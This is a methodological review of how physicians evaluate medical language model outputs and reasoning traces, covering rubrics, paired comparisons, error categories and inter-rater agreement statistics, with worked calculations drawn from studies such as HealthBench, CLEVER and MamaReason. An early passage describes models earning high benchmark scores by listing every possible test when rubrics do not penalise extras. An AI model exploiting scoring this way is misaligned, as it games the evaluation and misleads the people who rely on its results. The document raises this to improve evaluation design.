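Yes/no criteria are most useful when physicians write them for a particular case, because each criterion can then specify the exact action that matters. They can help reviewers catch omissions, which are easy to miss in ordinary reading because nothing on the page is wrong. But a list covers only the problems its writers anticipated, and the total score can mislead if every item counts equally.

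Jiang and colleagues' review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues that used five difficult scenarios and 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical for safety. A plain percentage of criteria met would have hidden most of this gap. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives each criterion a weight and subtracts points for harmful content. Jiang and colleagues also recommend capping the total score when an answer omits something critical.

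If scoring doesn't deduct points for unnecessary answers, a model can earn a high score by listing everything. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on five cases about managing patients, where its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. A critic writing as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring favoured long answers. One question had 22 items worth 19 points in total, with no deductions for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and asking whether the patient could afford food each earned one point.

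The objection is good, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 can also write long lists, and its median on the same cases was only 42%. A fair comparison would set the same length limit for doctors and models, or subtract points for tests that could harm the patient.

Reference steps, as in MedThink-Bench, are a narrower kind of checklist. MedR-Bench, another test set of this kind, has 1,453 cases with reference reasoning from published case reports. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of its results, models wrote mostly accurate steps but omitted critical ones. A reviewer who only checked whether each sentence was true would have missed these omissions.

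The format works badly when there are several good ways to reach the answer. A doctor might identify a lung infection from the timing and the X-ray, or from a sputum culture, and if the reference contains only one of these, an answer that uses the other will lose marks. Under Jiang and colleagues' rubric, reviewers give credit for any clinically defensible equivalent, which is fairer, but they need enough expertise to recognise one. Completeness and correctness also need separate scores, because coverage of checklist items correlated only weakly with accuracy in ExpertLongBench, a test of long expert documents in nine fields including medicine.

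### Choosing between two outputs

Reviewers often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score either one. Paired choice can detect small differences that a five-point scale would miss, and it doesn't matter if one reviewer is stricter than another. But the preferred answer may still be unsafe, because the choice only ranks the two answers against each other. Reviewers may also favour whichever answer is longer, smoother or first on the screen.

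In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025), doctors compared outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those from medical models made by John Snow Labs, the medical AI company that developed the CLEVER method. The doctors saw the outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately. They could choose either output, "neutral" if neither was better, or "none" if neither was good enough. The "none" option is important in medicine because without it, the less dangerous of two dangerous answers would count as a success.

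When comparing the factuality of clinical summaries, the doctors preferred the company's smaller model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, and judged the two equal 22% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, the doctors preferred the company's model "45% to 92% more often". These are relative differences, and the absolute differences are about 11 to 23 percentage points. On open-ended medical questions, the smaller model did not beat GPT-4o for clinical relevance.

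Kocaman also had three doctors judge the same material again two weeks later, without seeing their earlier choices. About 17% of the labels changed. Such changes largely average out over hundreds of comparisons, but they make any single choice less certain. The doctors agreed with each other far less than with their own earlier choices. When they compared the smaller model with GPT-4o on factuality, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the formula. Since each doctor repeated most choices, they were probably applying different standards of factuality rather than choosing at random.

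John Snow Labs had a clear interest in the result, having built the winning models. It also designed the evaluation and hired the doctors, whom the paper describes as employees in one passage and external contractors in another. The paper declares no conflicts of interest. Blinding, which can stop doctors from favouring a name, can't correct for the choice of criteria. Kocaman acknowledges that training for brevity may explain the company's lead on conciseness, one of only three criteria. The study is therefore weak evidence that the company's models are better. Other teams could still usefully copy the "none" option and the repeat ratings.

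The doctors in CLEVER compared summaries and answers, not reasoning traces. To compare traces, reviewers would have to read two long texts for every choice, and a preference alone would not show which step was faulty.

### Sorting comments into error types

Free comments can record errors that nobody thought to put in a rubric. The difficulty comes afterwards, when someone has to turn the comments into categories. Moëll and colleagues did this with their clinician's notes on the seven exam questions that DeepSeek R1 got wrong, and Moëll and colleagues' preprint gives each failure an error type:

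| Question | What went wrong | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| Baby vomiting bile | Favoured a complete blockage of the bowel, although symptoms began at three weeks | Anchoring bias |
| Respiratory failure | Gave too much weight to scarring in the lung artery | Etiology confusion |
| Blocked blood supply to a limb | Chose surgery without first giving heparin | Protocol violation |
| Porphyria cutanea tarda, a skin disease | Chose a drug over removing blood, because a blood test for iron was normal | Lab misinterpretation |
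| Properties of an enzyme | Gave the enzyme a high maximum speed instead of a low one | Isoform confusion |
| Heart vessel still open after preterm birth | Chose surgery before trying a drug | Therapeutic window error |
| Flushing caused by niacin, a cholesterol drug | Replaced niacin instead of treating the flushing | Overinvestigation |

The seven failures each have a different label, so the labels show no pattern. But in four of them (the limb, the skin disease, the heart vessel and the flushing), the model recognised the condition and then chose the wrong next treatment. Whether a review finds a common weakness or unrelated errors can therefore depend on how broad its categories are.

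The labels may also fit the comments poorly. For the patient with flushing, the preprint lists the flaw as ignoring the timing of the drug's effect. But the clinician criticised only the choice of treatment, and wrote that the trace correctly identified niacin as the cause and appropriately ruled out other explanations. Two people sorting the comments independently would probably have noticed the mismatch.

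The seven cases show that R1 can make each of these mistakes, which is useful for anyone writing criteria for a larger review, but they are far too few to show how common each type is. A type that appears once in seven failures could account for 0.4% to 58% of the model's errors, and the group of four could account for 18% to 90%. If a type causes a fifth of all errors, there is still about a one in five chance that seven failures would include no example of it.

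The study also cannot show that anchoring or any other reasoning pattern leads R1 to wrong answers, because the same patterns might be just as common in the 93 traces with right answers. The clinician also knew that all seven answers were wrong, which makes it easier to find fault with the reasoning. To test whether R1 tends to choose the wrong next treatment, a team could define that category in advance, mix traces with right and wrong answers, and have two clinicians label them without seeing the answer key.

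## Calculating agreement between reviewers

Two clinicians who label the same traces will agree on some of them by chance, so a raw count of matches overstates how well they recognise flaws. Most agreement coefficients subtract an estimate of this chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it. For one set of 100 outputs worked through below, different coefficients give results from −0.05 to 0.89.

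*MamaReason* includes a small clinician review and publishes the counts in enough detail to recalculate agreement. HelpMum Africa adapted the MamaReason model from Google's Gemma 4 for diagnosis in maternal and child health. Two clinicians reviewed the model's reasoning traces on the same 35 cases, answering seven yes/no questions and giving one rating from 1 to 5. The team selected the cases and included many failures; an automatic evaluator had marked 25 of the 35 diagnoses wrong. The clinicians could see the evaluator's verdicts while they scored.

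### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

One yes/no question was whether the model overthinks. To answer yes, reviewers had to identify at least three redundant passes through the possible diagnoses without new information and support the answer with a quotation.

| | Clinician 2: yes | Clinician 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1: yes | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Clinician 1: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
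| Total | 12 | 23 | 35 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases with matching answers, here (7 + 15) / 35, or 62.9%. It is easy to understand and every study should report it, but it makes no allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To estimate p_e, Cohen's method keeps each reviewer's rate of yeses and noes but assumes that they fall on cases at random. Clinician 1 flagged 15 of 35 cases and clinician 2 flagged 12, so:

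p_e = (15 × 12 + 20 × 23) / 35² = 640 / 1,225 = 0.5224

κ = (0.6286 − 0.5224) / (1 − 0.5224) = 0.222

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The two clinicians therefore achieved a little over a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

With only 35 cases, that estimate is very imprecise. An approximate standard error is:

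√(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.6286 × 0.3714 / 35) / 0.4776 = 0.171

The 95% interval is 0.222 ± 1.96 × 0.171, or −0.11 to 0.56, which is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the formula treats the 35 cases as independent, but they come from 25 pairs of similar patients. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 390 cases at the same rates.

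Cohen's kappa is suitable when the same two reviewers sort every output into unordered categories, such as yes and no or a list of error types.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

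With linear weights, disagreement is the number of points between the two scores. With quadratic weights it is the square of that number, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

The MamaReason clinicians rated clinical acceptability from 1 to 5. They gave the same score on 15 cases, differed by one point on 14 and by two points on six. The average gap was 26/35, or 0.74 points. Pairing each of clinician 1's scores with a randomly chosen score from clinician 2 would give an average gap of 0.93 points, so linearly weighted kappa is 1 − 0.74/0.93, or 0.20. Kappa is 0.30 with quadratic weights and 0.14 without weights. Readers cannot interpret a weighted kappa unless the paper names the weights.

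Some papers instead count close scores as agreement. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes case reports about rare diseases. It compares a model judge's scores with clinicians' scores in 30 paired assessments, and counts scores within two points of each other on a ten-point scale as agreeing. By that count, agreement was highest for omissions (26 of 30) and lowest for factuality (23 of 30). But quadratic-weighted kappa was lower for omissions (0.69) than for factuality (0.74). The omission scores were probably closer together, which makes it more likely that two scores fall within two points of each other by chance.

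### More than two reviewers

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to panels of more than two reviewers. Each output needs the same number of ratings, but they don't have to come from the same people. Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same rating, averaged over outputs. If three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that output contributes 1/3. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

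Suppose three clinicians read 30 traces. All three call 20 traces sound and 4 unsound. On the other 6, two clinicians say sound and one says unsound. Observed agreement is (24 + 6 × 1/3) / 30, or 0.867. Of the 90 ratings, 18 are "unsound", so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It can deal with any number of reviewers, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores, so it suits a review in which some clinicians read only part of the sample. Its form is:

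α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output. D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole data set. For the overthinking question, 13 of 35 pairs disagree, so D_o is 0.371. Two ratings drawn at random from all 70 disagree with probability 0.481, which is D_e. Alpha is therefore 0.23, almost the same as Cohen's kappa.

### When nearly every output is sound

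These coefficients have similar values for overthinking because both clinicians flagged a sizable share of the cases. Many medical reviews look for much rarer faults.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 outputs. Both call 90 of them sound, and each calls five others unsound that the other reviewer accepts. They agree on 90% of outputs, but each uses "sound" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or −0.05. If the same 90% agreement had consisted of 45 outputs that both called sound and 45 that both called unsound, kappa would have been 0.80.

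Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have proposed several coefficients that are less sensitive to it. All use the same formula as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently.

| Coefficient | How it estimates chance agreement | Chance agreement here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | From each reviewer's own rates | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| PABAK and Randolph's kappa | 1 divided by the number of categories | 0.5 | 0.80 |
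| Gwet's AC1 | 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all ratings that are "unsound" | 0.095 | 0.89 |

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) equals 2 × p_o − 1 for two reviewers and two categories, so it is percent agreement on a different scale and adds no information. Randolph's kappa applies the same idea to more reviewers and categories. For AC1 with Q categories, chance agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) over the categories, divided by Q − 1.

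The argument for Gwet's AC1 is that people rarely guess. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, cites Gwet's objection that Cohen's estimate of chance agreement can reach 1, although it should not exceed 0.5. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also regard kappa as biased when agreement and prevalence are high, and set out the advantages of AC1. Preferring AC1 is reasonable if the aim is to describe how often two people give the same label.

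AC1 is less convincing if the aim is to find unsafe outputs. In the example, the reviewers raised five objections each and had none in common. An AC1 of 0.89 could easily lead a reader to think that they recognise the same flaws, but there is no evidence of this in the ratings. The near-zero kappa is a better reflection of how far they agree on flaws, though ten objections are too few to settle the question. If the reviewers had shared two of their five objections, kappa would have been 0.37.

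The seven yes/no questions in the MamaReason review show how often this matters. In the table, a flag always means a problem, so for the last two questions it means that a clinician judged the trace inconsistent with the answer or disputed the automatic verdict. The paper reports kappa, and PABAK and AC1 are calculated from its counts.

| Problem | Flags by clinician 1 / clinician 2 / both | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
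|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 15 / 12 / 7 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Underthinking | 13 / 3 / 1 | 60% | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Missed critical information | 3 / 1 / 0 | 89% | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Misweighted finding | 4 / 1 / 0 | 86% | −0.05 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hallucinated finding | 2 / 0 / 0 | 94% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Trace inconsistent with answer | 9 / 1 / 0 | 71% | −0.05 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
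| Automatic verdict wrong | 9 / 2 / 2 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Agreement looks highest for hallucinated findings, where clinician 1 flagged two cases and clinician 2 flagged none. On the four questions where they shared no flags, the clinicians raised 21 flags in total. A developer looking for traces with a missed or invented finding would get a different list from each clinician.

A simple remedy is to report agreement on the flags themselves, calculated as twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both reviewers. This is 52% (14/27) for overthinking, 36% (4/11) for disputed verdicts, and 0% for hallucinated findings. A team can calculate agreement the same way for outputs that reviewers call sound, which gives 95% (180/190) in the 100-output example. Readers learn more from these two figures than from an argument over which single coefficient is right,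 and they learn even more from the full two-by-two table.

### Three studies with few low ratings

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had a language model label health questions by risk, purpose and topic. Two physicians then rated how reasonable the labels were for a sample of 80 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was above 4.8, and the physicians gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. The same statistical problem applies to ratings of medical reasoning.

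The paper attributes the low kappas to the paradox and describes the ratings as genuine consensus, with only borderline disagreements. This description is fair for the good labels. But 3% to 6% of the paired ratings were more than one point apart, which is hard to call borderline on a five-point scale. The published percentages also imply that 11 labels got a rating below 4 from at least one physician, and only one got such a rating from both. Although the study is good evidence that physicians found most labels acceptable, it only weakly supports the claim that they agree on which ones were not.

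For Med-PaLM 2, three physicians rated each of 140 answers on 12 questions. Singhal and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa over Krippendorff's alpha because some faults, such as signs that the model had misunderstood the question, were rare. Randolph's kappa was above 0.8 for ten of the questions and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the two about missing and unnecessary content.

Those values are high partly because the physicians rarely flagged a fault. They saw no sign of a misunderstood question in 98.6% of their ratings. Three people who each flagged a random 1.4% of answers, without reading them, would agree with one another 97.2% of the time and get a Randolph's kappa of 0.94. A high value on that question therefore can't show that the physicians would recognise the same misunderstandings. The team had a sound reason to avoid alpha, but Randolph's kappa only hides the fact that the sample contained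 very few faults to agree about.

Kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category. Chu and colleagues also asked whether each report contained any hallucinated content, and both the model judge and the clinicians passed the report in all 30 assessments. Observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, and the paper correctly reports it as undefined. The 30 matching passes don't show whether the judge would catch a hallucination, because neither the judge nor the clinicians recognised one. The assessments also covered only ten cases.

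A team that wants to know whether reviewers recognise serious errors needs a sample with enough of them, whichever agreement coefficient it uses. It can get one by stratifying or by planting known errors in some traces. It has to report doing this, because kappa depends on how common the flaws are. MamaReason's kappas come from a sample with many failures and do not carry over to the model's ordinary output.

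### Intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, most teams report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The rest comes from noise and differences in reviewers' strictness. The common forms of ICC divide this remainder differently, and *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes three of them.

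| Form | When it applies | Effect of a consistently stricter reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | Different reviewers read different outputs, so strictness can't be separated from noise | Lowers the ICC |
| ICC(2,1) | The same reviewers read every output and stand for a larger group of clinicians | Lowers the ICC |
| ICC(3,1) | The same reviewers read every output and are the only ones of interest | Usually none |

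The second number is 1 for the reliability of a single reviewer, or the number of reviewers on the panel for the reliability of their average rating.

*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, gives the formula for ICC(2,1). It uses mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom:

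ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSR − MSE) / n)

MSB, MSR and MSE are the mean squares for variation between outputs, variation between reviewers and residual variation. The number of reviewers is k, and the number of outputs is n. Leaving out the last term of the denominator gives ICC(3,1). Also replacing MSE with the mean square within outputs gives ICC(1,1).

For the acceptability scores in MamaReason, MSB is 0.910, MSR is 4.629 and MSE is 0.423. With two reviewers and 35 cases, ICC(2,1) is 0.487 / (0.910 + 0.423 + 0.240), or 0.31. Clinician 2 scored about half a point higher on average (4.09 against 3.57). ICC(3,1) excludes that difference and is 0.37. If a different pair of clinicians had scored each case, the right form would have been ICC(1,1), which is 0.25 for these numbers.

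ICC(2,1) is usually the best choice for expert review, because readers want to know what would happen with other clinicians. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans after heel-bone surgery, used the two-way random form for this reason and because every rater had seen every scan. ICC(3,1) is defensible when a fixed panel compares two models, because a strict reviewer lowers both models' scores equally and the difference between the scores stays the same. If a score has to clear a threshold, such as an average of 4 before release, ICC(3,1) is not defensible because the result would depend on who was on the panel.

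An ICC also falls when the outputs are all about equally good, for the same reason that kappa does. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons score 90 chatbot answers from 1 to 4, and 207 of the 270 accuracy ratings were 4. The ICC for a single surgeon was only 0.25, because the answers differed so little that even small disagreements between surgeons made up most of the variation.

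### One reviewer or the average of a panel

A panel's average is more reliable than any one member's score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

panel ICC = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the ICC for one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers on the panel. Rearranging the formula gives r = panel ICC / (k − (k − 1) × panel ICC).

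*Faithful or Just Plausible?* used ICC(2,k) for its five physicians' ratings, which measures the reliability of the panel's average rating. An ICC of 0.49 for a panel of five implies 0.49 / (5 − 4 × 0.49), or about 0.16, for one physician, so taking 0.49 as the reliability of a typical reviewer would overestimate it about threefold.

Kara and Işık report both figures, which more papers should do. The last column below applies the Spearman–Brown formula to their single-surgeon results.

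| Quality rated | ICC, one surgeon | ICC, average of three | Surgeons needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.524 | 0.768 | 3 |
| Completeness | 0.324 | 0.590 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.500 | 9 |
| Patient safety | 0.246 | 0.494 | 10 |
| Clarity | 0.211 | 0.445 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.154 | 0.353 | 17 |

Agreement is highest for overall quality, partly because that score is the sum of four others (completeness, patient safety, clarity and relevance), and adding up items reduces noise much as adding reviewers does. For patient safety, half the variation in the three surgeons' average score came from something other than differences between the answers. Having ten surgeons rate each answer is unrealistic, so a team with results like these would do better to make the safety item more precise or find harder questions.

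The choice between reporting a single-rater or an average-rater ICC depends on how people will use the scores. *Better Together*, a study of how assessors rate US intelligence reports, recommends the average-rater form if future users will also average scores from several raters, and the single-rater form if they will rely on one. A hospital that plans to have one clinician check each output should therefore look at the single-rater ICC, even if the published evaluation used a panel.

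Averages can also hide one reviewer's low score. In Kara and Işık's study, one surgeon gave Gemini's answers about showering and wound discharge a 2 for patient safety. The other two gave 3 or 4, and both averages stayed at 3 or above. That surgeon may have been wrong, but a team that looks only at averages wouldn't know to check.

### Where "substantial" comes from

Papers often translate coefficients into words. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on any calculation of how much disagreement is safe in medicine or elsewhere.

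The same ratings can also be given different agreement labels, depending on whether the ICC is for a single reviewer or for the average of several. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, in which four reviewers scored treatment guidelines for a blood-vessel disease, reports a single-reviewer ICC of 0.73 as substantial and an ICC of 0.91 for the four reviewers' average scores as almost perfect. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second figure from the first, so the better label reflects only the averaging.

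In the personality disorder study, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, labelled "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, labelled "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers it inappropriate to use Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because kappa and AC1 are not comparable. The two coefficients also ranked two other pairs differently. One pair had the lower kappa (0.600 against 0.737) but the higher AC1 (0.840 against 0.820).

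Differing scales for interpreting the ICC add to the confusion. Kara and Işık describe their panel ICC of 0.494 for patient safety as poor, using Koo and Li's criteria. It would be fair by Cicchetti's cut-offs, which the heel-bone study used. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* lists Cicchetti's cut-offs but credits them to Koo and Li.

MamaReason's kappa of 0.22 for overthinking counts as "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, but its interval runs from below zero into the "moderate" range. Reporting the coefficient's name and value, its interval and the raw counts is far more useful than using these labels. Whether the agreement is good enough depends on the decision. Noisy scores can be enough to rank two models on average quality if there are plenty of cases, but not to clear a single answer about drug doses.

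### Agreement is not validity

Reviewers can agree on a wrong label. Rajkomar and colleagues first checked their labels by comparing two language models, which agreed 90% of the time with an average kappa of 0.77. They recruited the physicians because both models could be giving the same wrong label. For a separate set of fitness data, they had used fixed keyword rules, which wrongly marked all 1,750 prompts as involving obesity and respiratory disease. These rules would have scored perfectly on a consistency test because they give the same result every time. The team left those labels out of the analysis.

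Clinician reviewers can share a source of error. Both MamaReason reviewers, for example, saw the automatic verdict, which may have made their answers more similar. Agreement of this kind raises kappa and the ICC as much as agreement that comes from reading the trace carefully.

Low agreement limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a reviewer's scores and the average of an unlimited number of similar reviewers is the square root of the ICC. An ICC of 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.40, so one such reviewer's scores poorly predict even what clinicians in general would think. A panel with an ICC of 0.49 reaches 0.70. But even an unlimited panel could be wrong about the medicine, and adding similar reviewers would not reveal the mistake. To check for this, a team has to compare the ratings with something the reviewers did not supply, such as a later laboratory result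 or errors the team planted in the traces beforehand.

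## How far clinicians agree and why they differ

When physicians checked the same medical answer against the same yes/no criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases from OpenAI's HealthBench conversations. Each case paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians graded finished answers, not reasoning traces.

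Some agreement would occur by chance. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%, so their chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 0.225/0.354, or roughly 0.36, which is low for trained physicians answering yes/no questions.

### Where the variation comes from

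Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in the yes/no labels into three parts:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Physician (some pass more answers than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

Differences between individual physicians account for only a small share of the disagreement, so few disagreements happen because one physician is generally stricter. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty made little difference either.

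The paper's statistical model has no term for the case, so the residual includes differences in quality between answers as well as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. If both physicians rate one answer as clearly good and another as clearly bad, the difference between those answers ends up in the residual. The paper treats the whole residual as noise, and therefore goes too far in concluding that the limit on agreement is "largely structural".

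The published figures allow a rough correction. With two graders per case, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125. The total variance at a 77% pass rate is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. About 64% of the variation is therefore between physicians grading the same case, and 36% is between cases. The 36% matches the chance-corrected agreement because it is the same calculation. Subtracting the criterion's share from the 36% leaves about 21% for differences in quality that physicians agree on, and subtracting the physician's share from the 64% leaves about 61% for disagreement that strictness does not explain. Around a quarter of the residual is therefore agreement, and the rest is still large and needs explaining.

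### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The best clue to why clinicians differ comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. Physicians had tagged the prompts in these cases by type of uncertainty in a separate consensus process.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
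| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. If the evidence for a treatment is mixed, two physicians can easily agree that the model should say so, and check whether it did. But if a parent asks for a drug dose without giving the child's weight, one physician may accept a general dose range and another may insist that the model ask for the weight first.

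Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect as modest because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. That statistic understates the effect, because whether two people disagree on a case is partly due to chance, so even a large difference in rates explains little of the variance. If the prompts with missing context had produced disagreements as rarely as the others, this subset would have had about 31% fewer disagreements.

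The missing context may not have caused those splits, however. The comparison does not adjust for the criterion, and physicians may have graded the incomplete prompts on different criteria from the other prompts, such as whether the model asked for more information. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate in HealthBench, at 30%.

### Borderline answers

Physicians also split more often when an answer is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of passing grades. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below half.

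Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because quality and disagreement are both calculated from the same grades. An answer that almost always passes leaves little room for disagreement. When the team left the case in question out of the quality measure, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, but the pattern remained. The evidence for agreement is stronger on good answers than on bad ones, because the "below half" group ranges from very poor answers to ones whose grades were almost evenly split.

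Splits are harder to interpret because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Suppose every case had a clear answer and each physician independently got 13% of them wrong. Two physicians would then split on 22.5% of cases. The same rate would result if physicians as a group were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Four graders per case would help distinguish these situations, because two-against-two ties would make up about 8% of cases in the first and 17% in the second.

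Having physicians grade the same case twice would also help, but none of the physicians in HealthBench did this. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between physicians could therefore arise because individual physicians are inconsistent.

### When every answer scores well

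In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how reliability changes with the answers under review. Three experts in obstetrics or midwifery rated answers about postpartum care from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 on a five-point scale. The models first answered 30 standard questions based on guidelines, then questions from 120 women who had recently given birth.

| | Average correctness, ChatGPT / DeepSeek | Panel ICC, correctness | Panel ICC, safety |
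|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 4.00 / 3.88 | 0.435 | 0.406 |
| Women's own questions | 4.75 / 3.35 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

The same panel looks unreliable in the first row and reliable in the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that scores for the standard questions were bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers an ICC. The same thing happened in Kara and Işık's study. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports the same effect on chance-corrected agreement for two small models whose answers physicians mostly marked wrong.

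The 0.895 also needs careful interpretation because Zhao and colleagues pooled the two models' answers. In the second stage, about 70% of the variation in final correctness scores came from the gap between the models. The experts clearly agreed that ChatGPT was better, but they may have agreed much less about which of its answers were weak. Some ratings are also suspiciously uniform. For example, all 120 women gave DeepSeek exactly 3 for satisfaction.

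### Junior and senior physicians

HealthBench can't show whether junior and senior physicians apply the same standards. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, using a Chinese test set with 30 yes/no criteria for each patient case. Two groups of physicians independently graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases, giving 82,500 pairs of decisions. The first group had 80 residents and 10 attending physicians, and the second had 45 physicians, all attending or more senior.

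The study measures agreement with macro-F1, the average of agreement on criteria marked as met and agreement on criteria marked as not met. Each is calculated like the agreement on flags in the MamaReason review. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772. Both groups marked just over half the criteria as met, so random marking would give about 0.50. The mean therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54.

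That is higher than HealthBench's 0.36, but the studies differ in too many ways to conclude that seniority hardly matters. Physicians in ClinConsensus worked with additional checkers, who may have removed some errors. The study also doesn't report agreement within each group, so it is unclear whether a resident and a senior physician differ more than two senior physicians do.

Its examples are more informative about why physicians differ. In one, a patient with long-standing diabetes reports dizziness, chest tightness and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview, but agreement between the groups on its answer was 0.253, compared with 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. Many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care or a warning not to adjust medication without advice. Claude's answer left several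 of these implicit, and the physicians differed on whether general advice should count.

The differences in agreement between models may partly reflect who graded them, and not only how easy their answers are to grade. The four models with the highest agreement were the only ones with more than 20 graders in the senior group. The other seven had between 4 and 12, and in a group that small, one person's unusual standard has more influence.

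### Matching the response to the cause

When clinicians disagree, the right response depends on why. For example, two clinicians might disagree about whether the treatment recommended in a reasoning trace for the stroke patient with pneumonia is suitable.

| Cause of the split | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer missed something | The trace calls a normal white-cell count raised, and only one reviewer noticed | Point it out and let both reconsider |
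| The criterion is unclear | The trace advises "treating the infection" but names no drug | Specify whether general advice counts |
| The case lacks a fact | The notes don't mention whether he is allergic to penicillin | Add the fact, or require the trace to ask |
| The reviewers weigh risks differently | One would cover resistant bacteria immediately, and the other would wait for the sputum culture | Keep both ratings |

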